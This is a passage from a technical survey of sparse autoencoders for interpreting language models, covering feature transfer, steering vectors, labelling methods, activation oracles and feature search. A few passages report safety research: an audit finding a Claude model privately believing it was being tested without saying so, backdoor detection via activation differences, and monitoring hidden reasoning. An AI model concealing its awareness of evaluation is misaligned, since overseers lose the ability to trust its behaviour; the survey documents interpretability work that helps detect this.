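
At layer 31, the best features were about 80% accurate on SQuAD. Several did well on the equations, a few did well on IDK and the celebrity questions, and all did badly on BoolQ. Rewording the prompt made little difference, so the features weren't tied to the exact template. Combining several features improved accuracy on SQuAD but gave no gain elsewhere over the best single feature. (A linear classifier trained directly on the activations also generalised unevenly.)

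Heindrich and colleagues did find features with over 80% accuracy on each of the other datasets when they searched each one separately, but these weren't the features they had found with SQuAD. The high accuracy is unlikely to be a fluke of searching so many features. Even if all 131,000 features classified at random, the best would probably score only about 60% on the 600 celebrity questions.

The SAE may have split a general answerability feature into narrower ones, or "answerable" may be a human category that covers several different computations. Recognising a famous name has little in common with noticing an undefined variable, and the model may have no single direction for both. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a feature chosen on one dataset needs testing on others before it gets a general label.

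### Specialised text and the limits of a general dictionary

A general SAE has to spread its features over everything in its training text, which leaves few for any one subject. The 34-million-feature SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could list every borough.

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs only on medical text to see how much a narrower focus would help. They used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, or 50 million tokens. Gemma Scope's SAEs were trained on at least 80 times as many tokens, but the medical SAEs explained 15–20% more of the variance on medical text at the same L0 and damaged the model's predictions less.

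Their features were also more specialised, responding to topics such as infectious mononucleosis, hair cells in the ear, and the use of the enzyme catalase to tell bacteria apart. The Gemma Scope features that O'Neill and colleagues list for comparison respond to text such as the word "often", forms of "get", and the articles "a" and "an". Both lists are selections, so they illustrate the difference but do not measure it.

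The general SAEs may have done worse because their dictionaries lacked directions that the model uses for medicine. A linear function of the activation could predict more of Gemma Scope's reconstruction error than of the medical SAEs', as one would expect if those directions were missing.

Some of the advantage probably comes from format, because O'Neill and colleagues put all their examples into a uniform layout. An SAE trained on that layout can learn to reconstruct it easily, while Gemma Scope's SAEs were not trained specifically on it. A fairer comparison would also include medical text in other layouts, such as clinical notes. Still, the result is a good reason not to conclude much from the absence of a medical feature in a general SAE.

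### Using an autoencoder to detect unfamiliar text

If an SAE reconstructs unfamiliar text poorly, its errors can serve as a warning. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding typos to text. They trained a small GPT-2-style model on simple stories without typos, then trained SAEs on its activations. When every word contained a typo, nearly 30% more distinct features were active across the text at layer 6.

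The feature count also rose in Llama 3.1 8B, measured with an SAE released by Goodfire. Typos in 5% of the words lowered Llama's accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test from 66.7% to 51.0%. The feature count is harder to interpret for Llama, because a misspelled word often splits into more tokens, and more tokens can activate more features. The small model read one character at a time, so its results don't have this problem.

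Suresh and colleagues combined the reconstruction error and the active features into an "energy score":

energy = ‖r‖² / s + Σ z_j · ln((1 − p_j) / p_j)

Here, s is the median squared error on familiar text, and p_j is the fraction of familiar examples on which feature j is active. The second term gives more weight to rare features. A feature active on one example in a thousand has a weight of 6.9, compared with 2.2 for a feature active on one in ten.

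For the small model, typos in half the words raised the average score from 528 to 569. With typos in a fifth of the words, the scores overlapped considerably with those for clean text, so the method is better at detecting a shift across many texts than at judging a single one. A user can compute s and p_j for a released SAE from ordinary text without changing it. However, Suresh and colleagues used only SAEs trained with a penalty on coefficient size, while most recent releases use JumpReLU or TopK. With TopK, the number of active features hardly varies, so only the error and the rarity of the chosen features can provide a warning.

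### Testing whether a transferred autoencoder still works

The usual acceptance checks show whether an SAE works on its original model and ordinary text. A transferred SAE needs further tests:

1. Measure FVU, L0 and splice loss in three settings: the original model on ordinary text, the original model on the new text, and the new model on the new text. As in Galichin and colleagues' experiment, this shows whether the text or the model is responsible for any loss. Extreme activations should be left out, then checked separately.
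2. Compare the mean squared error as well as FVU. Activations on specialised text often vary less, so FVU can rise even when the error stays the same size.
3. Run the same text through both models and compare the coefficients of the features that matter, token by token. For a new kind of text, check instead that each feature still separates labelled examples.
4. Collect new examples that strongly activate each of these features and check whether the old description fits them.

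The first two tests have no established cutoff, but the increase in FVU from using a sparser SAE is a useful comparison. In Gemma Scope's 16K SAEs for the middle of Gemma 2 2B, roughly halving L0 raises FVU by about 0.04. A transfer that raises FVU by about the same amount is no worse for reconstruction than choosing the sparser SAE. If FVU doubles or L0 halves, a user should look for an SAE trained on a model or text closer to the new one.

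The explained ratio is useful only on tokens where the two models differ substantially. If two activations have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.9, their squared difference is 20% of their squared length. An SAE whose squared error is 10% of the squared length gets an explained ratio of 0.5. At a cosine similarity of 0.99, the squared difference is only 2%, and the same SAE gets a ratio of 5, which suggests it failed, although its reconstruction is just as good.

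A claim about a particular feature needs more support than passing the first two tests. Failing the third doesn't rule out using the SAE, since researchers studying fine-tuning may be looking for changes in a feature's activity. The fourth test is the most important for interpretation because it shows what activates the feature now.

### Steering vectors and differences of activations

Some vectors have the right number of dimensions for an encoder but aren't activations. A common example is a steering vector, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. One way to make one is to average the difference in activations, x⁺ − x⁻, over pairs of prompts where one shows the behaviour and the other doesn't. Passing the resulting vector through an SAE looks like an easy way to find out what it contains.

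Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, showed that this gives misleading answers. They made a steering vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They encoded it with a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 14, then did the same with a vector of zeros:

| Feature | Coefficient for the steering vector | Coefficient for the zero vector |
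|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

The zero vector's coefficients come entirely from the SAE's biases. The steering vector's coefficients are nearly the same because it is much shorter than a normal activation, so the biases mostly determine them. Mayne and colleagues also tried steering vectors for six other behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. Features 4888 and 15603 had the largest and second-largest coefficients every time.

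Ordinary activations have a strongly negative projection on feature 4888's direction whatever the text, and the feature's large positive bias cancels it. Subtracting one activation from another removes this shared component but leaves the encoder's bias in place. Making the resulting vector longer doesn't solve the problem, because scaling can't restore the missing component.

The encoder also can't represent negative coefficients. If a feature is more active on the prompts without the behaviour, the steering vector should have a negative coefficient for it, but the encoder gives zero. Mayne and colleagues found that, of the 100 features that differed most between the two kinds of prompt, 44 to 58 should have had negative coefficients, depending on the behaviour.

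A negative component can also activate the wrong feature. Feature 14004 was strongly active on the prompts without corrigibility, so the steering vector points away from it. Feature 3517 points in nearly the opposite direction to feature 14004, with a cosine similarity of −0.82. The SAE therefore gave feature 3517 a positive coefficient, although this feature was rarely active on either kind of prompt.

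Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding x⁺ and x⁻ separately and subtracting the coefficients. Both inputs are then real activations, and the result can be negative. If feature j is active on both, its bias cancels:

z_j⁺ − z_j⁻ = w_j · (x⁺ − x⁻)

If the feature is active on only one of them, the difference is that coefficient, with a minus sign if it comes from x⁻. If it is active on neither, the difference is zero. Averaging these differences over all the pairs describes the steering vector in terms of features.

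The drawback is that there are now two reconstruction errors. Since the decoder bias also cancels,

x⁺ − x⁻ = W_dec(z⁺ − z⁻) + (r⁺ − r⁻)

The last term can be larger than the difference itself. If activations typically lie 100 units from their mean and the SAE has an FVU of 0.2, each error is about 45 units long, and two unrelated errors give a combined error of about 63. If the two prompts' activations differ by only 30 units, the features for a single pair are unreliable. Averaging over 290 pairs, the number Mayne and colleagues used for their vector, would reduce random errors to about 4 units, but it wouldn't remove errors shared by every pair, such as those from a missing feature. A user can check by rebuilding the steering vector from the averaged coefficients and comparing it with the original.

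When the steering vector v is available but the prompts used to make it are not, one option is to take ordinary activations x, encode both x and x + v, and subtract the coefficients. Chopra did something similar by adding the main directions of change from fine-tuning to 500 activations and counting which features switched on or off. The result can depend on the activations used. Mayne and colleagues point out that the same vector could strengthen one feature in one context and weaken an opposing feature in another. It is best to use activations from the kind of text where the vector will be applied, and to keep v at the strength used for steering.

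The user can also ignore the encoder and solve for the coefficients with a method such as matching pursuit. This avoids the encoder's bias, as long as the user doesn't subtract the decoder bias from v. The method must allow negative coefficients, and even then the choice between a negative coefficient for feature 14004 and a positive one for feature 3517 may be arbitrary.

The same advice applies to the difference between a base model's activation and a fine-tuned model's activation on the same token. With a released SAE, the simplest approach is to encode each activation and subtract the results. The alternative is to train a new dictionary. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares an SAE that takes the difference as input, so its biases suit differences, with a crosscoder, which takes both activations joined end to end and learns one set of features for the pair. Both require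 training the dictionary and labeling its features from scratch.

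## Working out what a feature responds to and what it does

Encoding an activation gives a list of numbered features, and someone then has to work out what each one stands for. They can look at a feature's input side, the text that activates it, or its output side, the effect of its decoder direction on the rest of the model. The two sides may call for different labels. For example, a feature that is active on plural nouns might mainly make "are" and "were" more likely as the next word, so "plural nouns" and "promotes plural verbs" would both describe it.

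### Passages that activate a feature

To find what a feature responds to, a user typically runs a large collection of text through the model and the encoder, records the feature's coefficient on every token, and reads the passages where the coefficient is highest. The user then gives the feature a provisional label based on what those passages have in common.

The passages that activate a feature most strongly can make it seem more specific than it is. Those for Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, leave out its weaker response to other bridges. If a feature's coefficient peaks at 80 but usually lies between 5 and 15 when the feature is active, its top twenty passages come from a range it rarely reaches. It is better to split the range of nonzero coefficients into bands, read a few passages from each, and include some similar passages on which the feature is inactive.

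### Automatic descriptions and how to score them

Reading passages by hand is impractical for 16,000 features, let alone a million, so a language model receives each feature's passages with the active tokens marked and writes a short description. Bills and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 for neurons in GPT-2, according to *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026). Giving the model more context can make its descriptions vaguer, according to work by Juang and colleagues that Liu and Deng cite.

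A second step tests the description. Another language model, the judge, sees the description but not the feature's activity, and makes predictions about new text. There are four common versions:

- In simulation, the judge estimates the coefficient on each token, and the score is the correlation with the real coefficients. Cunningham and colleagues scored their features this way.
- In detection, the judge decides whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage.
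- In fuzzing, the judge sees a passage with some tokens marked and decides whether those are the tokens that activate the feature.
- In intervention scoring, the judge uses the description to predict what happens to the model's output when someone changes the coefficient.

Google DeepMind used detection for Gemma Scope 2. The model that wrote each description saw passages with and without the feature, and the judge then sorted a shuffled list of both kinds. At all four layers tested in the residual stream SAEs for Gemma 3 1B, features that were active more often were slightly less interpretable by this measure. Google DeepMind also found that a strong enough training penalty on frequent features could eliminate every feature active more than 10% of the time.

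Part of the difference may come from the test. If a feature is active only on Norwegian recipes, a rough description such as "Scandinavian text" is enough to separate its passages from random ones. A feature active on one token in twenty appears in most passages that aren't very short, so the passages without it are an unusual sample and may still look much like the passages where it is active.

### What Neuronpedia stores

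Neuronpedia has a page for each feature in the SAEs it hosts. The page shows passages that strongly activate the feature, a histogram of its coefficients, the tokens its decoder direction most promotes and suppresses, and usually one or more labels. Language models wrote most of the labels from a few strongly activating passages, and the page lists the model and method used for each. Visitors can also add labels.

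A typical automatic label for a Gemma Scope feature is "references to JSON objects and their properties in programming contexts". Even a label this specific has been through only the first of the two steps if it has no score. Lamsiyah and colleagues count the evidence for a feature description as weak if the description rests only on selected activating examples, and as moderate if it correctly predicts which unseen passages activate the feature and which don't. For stronger evidence, the description has to survive counterexamples and distinguish the feature from similar ones. Neuronpedia labels are therefore best used to search for candidate features, whose passages the user then reads.

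### The tokens a feature promotes

The last step of a language model multiplies the normalised residual stream by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector u_t for every token t in the vocabulary. The dot product of u_t with the normalised stream is the token's logit, the score that determines its probability. Because feature j adds z_j d_j to the stream, it directly raises the logit of any token whose u_t points in a similar direction to d_j. Ranking all tokens by u_t · d_j puts those the feature promotes at the top and those it suppresses at the bottom. This projection, often called the logit lens, requires no text and almost no computation.

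Liu and Deng list examples from layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B. Feature 0 promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled", and feature 7099 promotes "your" in several languages. The top tokens for feature 2250 include "trusted", "distrust" and "mistrust", so the list shows that the feature is about trust, but not whether it represents trust or distrust.

Any direction, even a random one, has ten tokens whose logits it raises most, so the list is informative only if its tokens are related. The list also shows only the feature's direct effect on the output. Later layers also use the feature, and its effect through them may matter more, especially if the feature is early in the model.

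Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) used these lists in automatic labelling, an approach they call output-centric. As Liu and Deng describe it, the method adds the promoted tokens to the material a language model uses to write a feature's description. An output description predicts what the model will write when the feature is active, so it needs a different test from an input description, which predicts which text activates the feature. McCann cites a finding by Huang and colleagues that a high explanation score doesn't necessarily predict what an intervention will do.

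### A description from the weights alone

Liu and Deng do without activating text and without a language model. They describe each feature by multiplying its two directions by the model's own weights, in four ways:

| Projection | Calculation | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | w_j with the embedding of every token | Which tokens activate the feature? |
| Output tokens | d_j with the unembedding vector of every token | Which next tokens does it promote? |
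| Query | d_j with the query matrix of each head in the next layer | What does a token with this feature look for? |
| Key | d_j with the key matrix of each head in the next layer | Which tokens attend to a token with this feature? |

Each head in an attention layer computes a query and a key for every token. A token attends most to the tokens whose keys have the largest dot product with its query. A feature can therefore change how information moves between tokens by altering a query or a key, even if it promotes no recognisable word.

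The model normalises the residual stream before using it. For all but the first projection, Liu and Deng apply this normalisation to each decoder direction d_j alone, as if it were the whole stream. For attention, they checked that this hardly changes the ranking of features, with rank correlations with unnormalised scores averaging between about 0.88 and 0.98.

Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if the top ten tokens in its list have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and the scores of the top hundred are concentrated on a few tokens. For the output projection, the cutoff for each of these three tests is the median at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. On average, 24% of features passed in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B.

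Those percentages depend mostly on the cutoffs. In the 2B model, moving the cutoffs from the 25th to the 75th percentile reduces the share from 50% to 10%. The spelling test also counts against a feature that promotes "doctor", "nurse" and "surgeon", although most people would call that a meaningful group. Llama 3 70B's answers about whether a feature's top five tokens shared one meaning closely matched the classification (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the comparison included only features that had passed all three tests or failed all three, which leaves out the difficult cases.

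The pattern across layers is more reliable, since the output projection gave nearly the same pattern at every cutoff. In both Gemma 2 models, the share of semantic features is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end. In Llama 3.1 8B, the pattern depends on which token projection is used. The share measured with the output projection rises from almost zero in the early layers to over 50% at the last layer, while the share measured with the input projection starts very high and is negligible after the first third of the model.

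Liu and Deng attribute the difference to how the models store their vocabulary. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them at the end, whereas Llama 3.1 8B uses separate matrices. A Gemma feature that responds to the token "ice" will therefore also appear to promote "ice". This suggests that many early Gemma features with a clear list of promoted tokens actually detect those tokens in the input, as their counterparts in Llama do. For early layers of Llama, the input projection is the more useful one for interpreting a feature.

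Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a related technique, the Jacobian lens, which tries to account for the later layers. It uses one matrix per layer to read out the concepts a model represents at that layer. Each matrix averages, over many token positions, how small changes at that layer affect what comes later. Their improved version, the J++ lens, first groups similar activations and largely discards the groups that give poor readouts. They use the lens to read activations, but because it is a linear map, a user could also apply it to a decoder direction.

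Liu and Deng simulated attention with every feature in the dictionary acting as a query and all features competing as keys. A query specialist is a feature that gives over 95% of its attention in some head to ten keys. A key hub is a feature that receives, on average, over 25% of the attention of the ten queries that attend to it most. Query specialists made up 40% of features in Gemma 2 2B, 54% in Gemma 2 9B and 10% in Llama 3.1 8B, while key hubs made up 3%, 6% and 1%, respectively. A real token has perhaps a hundred active features competing, not 16,000 or 32,000, so these figures describe tendencies in the weights rather than what happens on a given text.

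Features interact most strongly with attention in the middle layers of all three models, which is where Gemma has the fewest semantic features. In Gemma, the number of specialists also rises and falls every two layers. This matches the model's design, which alternates layers that attend only to nearby tokens with layers that attend to the whole text. Llama's layers don't alternate this way, and its number of specialists doesn't show the two-layer pattern.

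Semantic features are generally less involved in attention than other features in Gemma and in Llama's later layers. In Llama's early layers they are more involved, perhaps because passing on a token's identity requires a lot of attention.

To test whether the projections predict real effects, Liu and Deng ablated one feature, setting its coefficient to zero in the Neuronpedia passage where it was strongest, and measured what changed. They then did the same with a feature from the same layer that had failed the criteria but was active on the same token. They tested up to 100 such pairs per layer in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

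| Flagged features | Effect measured | Pairs where the flagged feature had the larger effect | Median effect, flagged | Median effect, partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Change in the logit of its top token | 88–100% | 0.8–7.1 | 0.02–0.13 |
| Query specialists | Change in what the token attends to (KL divergence) | 93–100% | 0.01–0.25 | 0.00004–0.0017 |
| Key hubs | Change in average attention from later tokens | 88–98% | 0.0001–0.003 | 0.00001–0.0002 |

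The ranges cover the layers tested. If nothing else changes, a logit change of 0.8 multiplies or divides a token's odds by about 2.2, and a change of 7.1 by more than a thousand. The largest effects were in the last layers of Gemma.

For semantic features, the comparison favors the flagged feature because it measures the effect on that feature's own top token, which there is no reason to expect its partner to affect. Liu and Deng also measured the change in the whole next-token distribution, and the flagged features still had much larger effects. A bigger problem is that they matched partners on the length of the decoder direction but not on the coefficient, while ablation removes a vector of length z_j‖d_j‖. The flagged feature was at its peak activation, while its partner only had to be active. In an SAE whose decoder directions all have length 1, matching on length has no effect. Some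 of the gap may therefore reflect a larger coefficient rather than a special role, and comparing pairs matched on z_j‖d_j‖ would show how much.

Ablation also can't test the input projection. Setting a feature's coefficient to zero shows what the feature does once active, but a user still needs text to find out what activates it.

### How labels fail

**Labels that are too broad.** Detection usually gives the judge about as many active passages as inactive ones, which hides how often a label is wrong in practice. Suppose the judge classifies about 95% of each kind correctly, and the feature is active in one passage in a thousand. Among 100,000 ordinary passages, the judge picks 95 of the 100 active ones but also 4,995 inactive ones. The feature is active in fewer than 2% of the 5,090 passages it picks.

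According to McCann, *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma et al., 2025) shows formally that a label's detection score gains more from covering the feature's passages than it loses from covering others. To correct for this, Ma and colleagues search for counterexamples, which are texts that resemble the activating passages and fit the label but leave the feature inactive, and then revise the label. Han and colleagues (2026) keep more than one explanation for each feature that has several meanings, and use an agent to test them.

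One can do the same by hand for an important feature. For a label such as "plural nouns", the test sentences might include "children" (plural without an s), "glass" (singular but ending in s), "she runs" (a verb ending in s) and the same noun in the singular and plural. If the feature is active on "glass" and inactive on "children", it responds to spelling. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the right controls depend on the label. A feature for a grammatical property should stay active on different words with that property, but a feature for a particular word need not stay active when the word changes.

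An accurate label may not identify a feature, because many features can share it. McCann examined 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that Marks and colleagues had labelled by hand, and found only 235 different labels. About 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other, and 101 were all called "plural nouns". In their notes on those 101, the original annotators mentioned algebra, scientific text, several languages and particular positions in a sentence. On average, knowing only a feature's label leaves the equivalent of about seven equally likely candidates.

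McCann expects automatic labels to be at least as bad, but the sample probably exaggerates the problem. Many of the labelled features cover the same few topics in grammar, and the human labels averaged only three words, much shorter than the JSON label above. The 101 "plural nouns" features come from 18 layers, and repetition across layers is natural because each layer has its own SAE. The ten features labelled "she" and the nine labelled "he" are more worrying, because each group comes from a single site in a single layer. McCann's count also misses some repetition, because it includes only identical wording and so treats "promotes plural verbs" and "predicts plural verbs" as different labels.

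Detection can't notice shared labels, because it compares a feature's passages with random text and never with another feature's. McCann proposes a discrimination score:

1. Find the features that tend to be active on the same text as feature f (for example, the eight most similar).
2. For each of these neighbours, g, take pairs of passages, with only f active in one and only g active in the other.
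3. Give the judge f's label and count how often it rates f's passage as the better match.

A label that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5, which is chance. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, the method takes roughly 32 times as much compute as one detection score, so it suits a shortlist better than a whole dictionary. McCann hasn't run it with a language model as judge. His alternative, which needs less compute, divides the detection score by the number of features that share the label, but slightly rewording a label would avoid that penalty.

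A label that passes these tests is a good description of a unit in the SAE. However, a high score doesn't show that the language model learned anything corresponding to the feature, because SAEs trained on activations from models with random weights can get similar scores.

### Reading activations directly in text

Some newer methods produce text instead of individual labels. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which still uses an SAE, inserts a feature's decoder direction into a language model's activations and fine-tunes the later layers to write an explanation of the feature. The trained model can explain features it wasn't trained on, including those of separately trained SAEs, without needing passages for them. A small adapter extends it to other language models. Its explanations need the same checks as any other label.

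*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen et al., 2025) introduced a method that doesn't need a dictionary of features. An activation oracle is a copy of the language model, fine-tuned to take activations as part of its prompt and answer questions about them. A researcher can ask in plain words whether the model represents the user as joking, without first finding a feature for it.

An oracle's answers are hard to check. By its developers' account, it is a black box that doesn't show what in the activation led to its answer, and it is neither reliable nor well calibrated. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, list made-up answers and vagueness as important problems. They also describe text inversion, in which an oracle may work out the input text from the activation and then answer from that text. A correct answer then provides no information about the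 model's internal state that wasn't already in the prompt. Their four changes to the training made oracles more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable.

Asking the oracle how sure it is doesn't solve this. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that an oracle's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. Keeping only answers that recur across several attempts can reduce made-up ones. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also not reliable evidence that the activation lacks it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for specific concepts and distinguishes between a concept's presence in an activation and an oracle's ability to put it into words. An SAE can also miss a concept that is present if its dictionary lacks a feature for it.

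Natural language autoencoders are more like SAEs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to turn an activation into text and another to turn the text back into the activation. The text replaces the sparse feature vector, and the reconstruction error is the training signal. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers backed up these findings with other methods, which is important because nothing in the training explicitly rewards explanations for being true or readable.

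*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares an oracle's answers with an autoencoder's explanations of the same activations and finds that they share only a minority of their concepts. The autoencoder's explanations were somewhat more useful for identifying the correct account of what the model was doing, though not on every task.

In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) question whether any of this training is necessary. They stored 26 million activations with the surrounding text and gave a language model agent tools to search them. The agent finds stored activations similar to the one under study, names what their texts have in common, removes the corresponding direction and searches again. Asked for the five main concepts in a passage, the agent covered more of them than either a Gemma Scope SAE or an oracle. The SAE's descriptions were often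 generic, and 24–31% of the oracle's concepts repeated earlier ones.

However, the test put the SAE at a disadvantage. Each method received the average activation over a whole passage, but an SAE's thresholds suit single tokens, so a feature that is strong on a few words can fall below its threshold in the average. On one of the two datasets, the agent also did poorly until Balasubramanian and Feizi added legal documents to its database. Being able to add documents is a real advantage of a searchable collection, but the SAE received no comparable help.

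An SAE provides something fixed to test, which generated text does not. Feature 7099 has the same encoder and decoder directions on every input, so anyone can look for counterexamples to its label or remove the feature and see what changes. An oracle's answer may be easier to read, but it doesn't come with a particular direction that a reader who doubts it could remove. The agent in *Retrieval is Enough* falls in between, because it returns a direction with each concept.

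*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, describes a change of priorities at Anthropic, which did much of the early work on SAEs. The interpretability team is moving away from its long-term aim of fully explaining models by breaking them into interpretable components, and now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may reveal less. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. In Lindsey's view, this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods for monitoring a model's activations directly.

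## Finding the features linked to a concept

Users often want to know which of an SAE's thousands of features track a concept, such as toxicity. Searching the labels on Neuronpedia is quick, but it can miss the right feature if the label is bad. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) describes a Gemma Scope feature that separates Italian examples from others almost perfectly. GPT-4o labelled it "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a search for "Italy" would miss it. Searching the coefficients instead of the labels avoids this problem.

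### Four ways to search

The simplest search uses only one text. The user encodes a token, sorts its active features by coefficient and reads the labels of the top ones. In an example from *Qwen-Scope*, a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese, and ranking the features active on that answer revealed a feature for Chinese text. The list covers everything about the token, including features that are active on almost any text, so it helps to give more weight to rare features.

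Comparing two sets of texts removes more of this background:

1. Collect texts with the property and texts without it, matched as closely as possible for length, topic and format.
2. Encode every text and reduce each feature's coefficients to one number per text.
3. For each feature, subtract its mean over the texts without the property from its mean over the texts with it.
4. Sort the features by the size of this difference, ignoring its sign, and test the top ones on new texts.

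The sign of a feature's association with a concept doesn't matter, because a feature can also indicate that the concept is absent. In Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, the best single feature for telling whether a historical figure was male responds to "references to female individuals".

The difference of means favours features with large coefficients. Two common alternatives are Cohen's d, which divides the difference by the feature's standard deviation within each group, and the difference in how often the feature is active at all. In this invented example, feature A is strong on nearly every text and feature B is weak but selective:

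| Score | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 30 − 20 = 10 | 2 − 0.1 = 1.9 |
| Cohen's d | 10 / 25 = 0.4 | 1.9 / 0.8 = 2.4 |
| Difference in frequency | 95% − 90% = 5 points | 90% − 5% = 85 points |

The difference of means ranks A first, although B is much more informative.

For a property that comes in degrees, such as how much a text reads like a story, the user can compute the correlation between each feature's coefficient and a graded score. Choosing a cutoff for this correlation is hard because a sparse feature can't reach a high value. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and a feature is active on exactly the top 1% of texts, always at the same strength. Its correlation with the score is only about 0.27.

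The fourth method fits a classifier to all the coefficients at once:

probability of the property = σ(b + β_1 z_1 + β_2 z_2 + … + β_m z_m)

Here σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, |β_1| + … + |β_m|, sets most of the weights to zero and leaves a short list of features. Kantamneni and colleagues first select the 16 or 128 features with the largest difference of means, then fit the classifier to those.

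Unlike a ranking, a classifier accounts for overlap between features. If two features respond to swearing, a ranking lists both, but a classifier may keep only one, and a slightly different sample of texts could make it keep the other. A feature with a weight of zero may therefore still be related to the concept.

### From tokens to texts

An SAE gives one set of coefficients per token, but labels usually apply to whole texts. Pooling turns the first into the second, and the choice of method can decide which features a search finds. Suppose a feature for insults has a coefficient of 40 on one word of a 200-token text and zero elsewhere:

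| Pooling | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0 | Misses features that are active only earlier in the text |
| Mean | 0.2 | Dilutes anything brief |
| Maximum | 40 | Tends to rise with the length of the text |
| Sum | 40 | Rises with the length of the text |

The last token's activation is suited to studying what the model is about to write, since it can draw on all the preceding text. It works less well for studying a property of the text itself, because that information may not be needed to predict what comes next and so may be missing from the activation.

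Text length can have a large effect on maximum pooling. A feature that is active at random on one token in a thousand will be active at least once in about 10% of 100-token texts, but in 63% of 1,000-token texts. If the texts with the property are longer, maximum pooling will pick out features that only reflect length.

### Chance and confounding

Testing every feature in a dictionary produces many false positives. With 24,576 features and the usual significance level of 0.05, about 1,200 would pass even if none had any connection to the property. To correct for this, the Holm–Bonferroni method requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05 / 24,576, or about 0.000002, the next one below 0.05 / 24,575, and so on. Another option is to repeat the whole search many times with shuffled labels and see how high the best score gets by chance.

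Small samples make the problem worse. If 16,384 features all classified 40 texts at random, the best would probably get about 80% right. The user therefore needs to measure accuracy on texts that weren't used to search for features or to choose the layer, SAE or number of features.

Testing a feature on held-out texts from the same source doesn't reveal a confound, because those texts contain it too. Kantamneni and colleagues found a single feature that distinguished ChatGPT text from human text with an AUC of 0.82. (AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) But the feature responded mainly to punctuation. In that dataset, the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space.

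A feature can also be narrower than it looks. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. This shows up only when researchers test the feature on a different kind of text, as with the answerability features that worked on one dataset and failed on others.

### A toxicity classifier made of a few features

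The Qwen team built a toxicity classifier for Qwen3 1.7B and 8B using only SAE features and a rule. They collected about 5,000 texts in each of 13 languages, half of them toxic, and used 4,000 per language to find features and 1,000 to test the classifier. At every layer, they ranked features by how much more often they were active on toxic texts than on clean ones and kept the top 1, 2, 5 or 10. The classifier labels a text toxic if any of these features is active on any token.

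In English, the best layer's F1 score was above 0.90 for both models. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are toxic) with recall (the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags). The baseline is 0.67, the score from calling every text in this test toxic. The best layers were in the middle to later part of each model, and using more than a few features added little.

The method needs few labels. With a tenth of the search data, it kept about 99% of its average score across the 13 languages. The layer whose top feature best separated the search texts was usually best or close to best on the test set, so the user doesn't have to test every layer.

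The team then applied the features found in English to the other languages. They worked well in several European languages, including Russian and French, but much less well in Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. The features transferred better in the larger model. Separate searches in each language also found some of the same features, with the most overlap between European languages and in the middle layers. Some of the features therefore seem to respond to more than particular English words. The weak results for Amharic are harder to interpret, since the model and its SAEs may have been trained on little Amharic text.

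*Qwen-Scope* doesn't compare the rule with a classifier trained on the original activations, so it isn't clear what the SAE adds to accuracy. The test set also contains far more toxic text than most real collections, so even if the rule scores well on it, most of what the rule flags in ordinary text could still be false alarms. Detection scores for labels have the same problem.

### Why GPT-2 small fails on "the keys"

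A contrastive search can also compare a model's failures with its successes. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) does this for indirect object identification, a standard test in interpretability research. A typical prompt is "When Anna and Tom went to the office, Tom gave the book to", and the correct continuation is "Anna". GPT-2 small completed 239 of 300 such prompts correctly and failed on 61.

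Moghadasi and Ghaderi encoded the activations entering layer 8 with a released SAE of 24,576 features and averaged the coefficients over the last three tokens. After Holm–Bonferroni correction, 146 features differed significantly between failures and successes. The top feature, 17491, had a Cohen's d of 2.93, with an average coefficient of 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes. Its Neuronpedia label refers to cryptographic keys.

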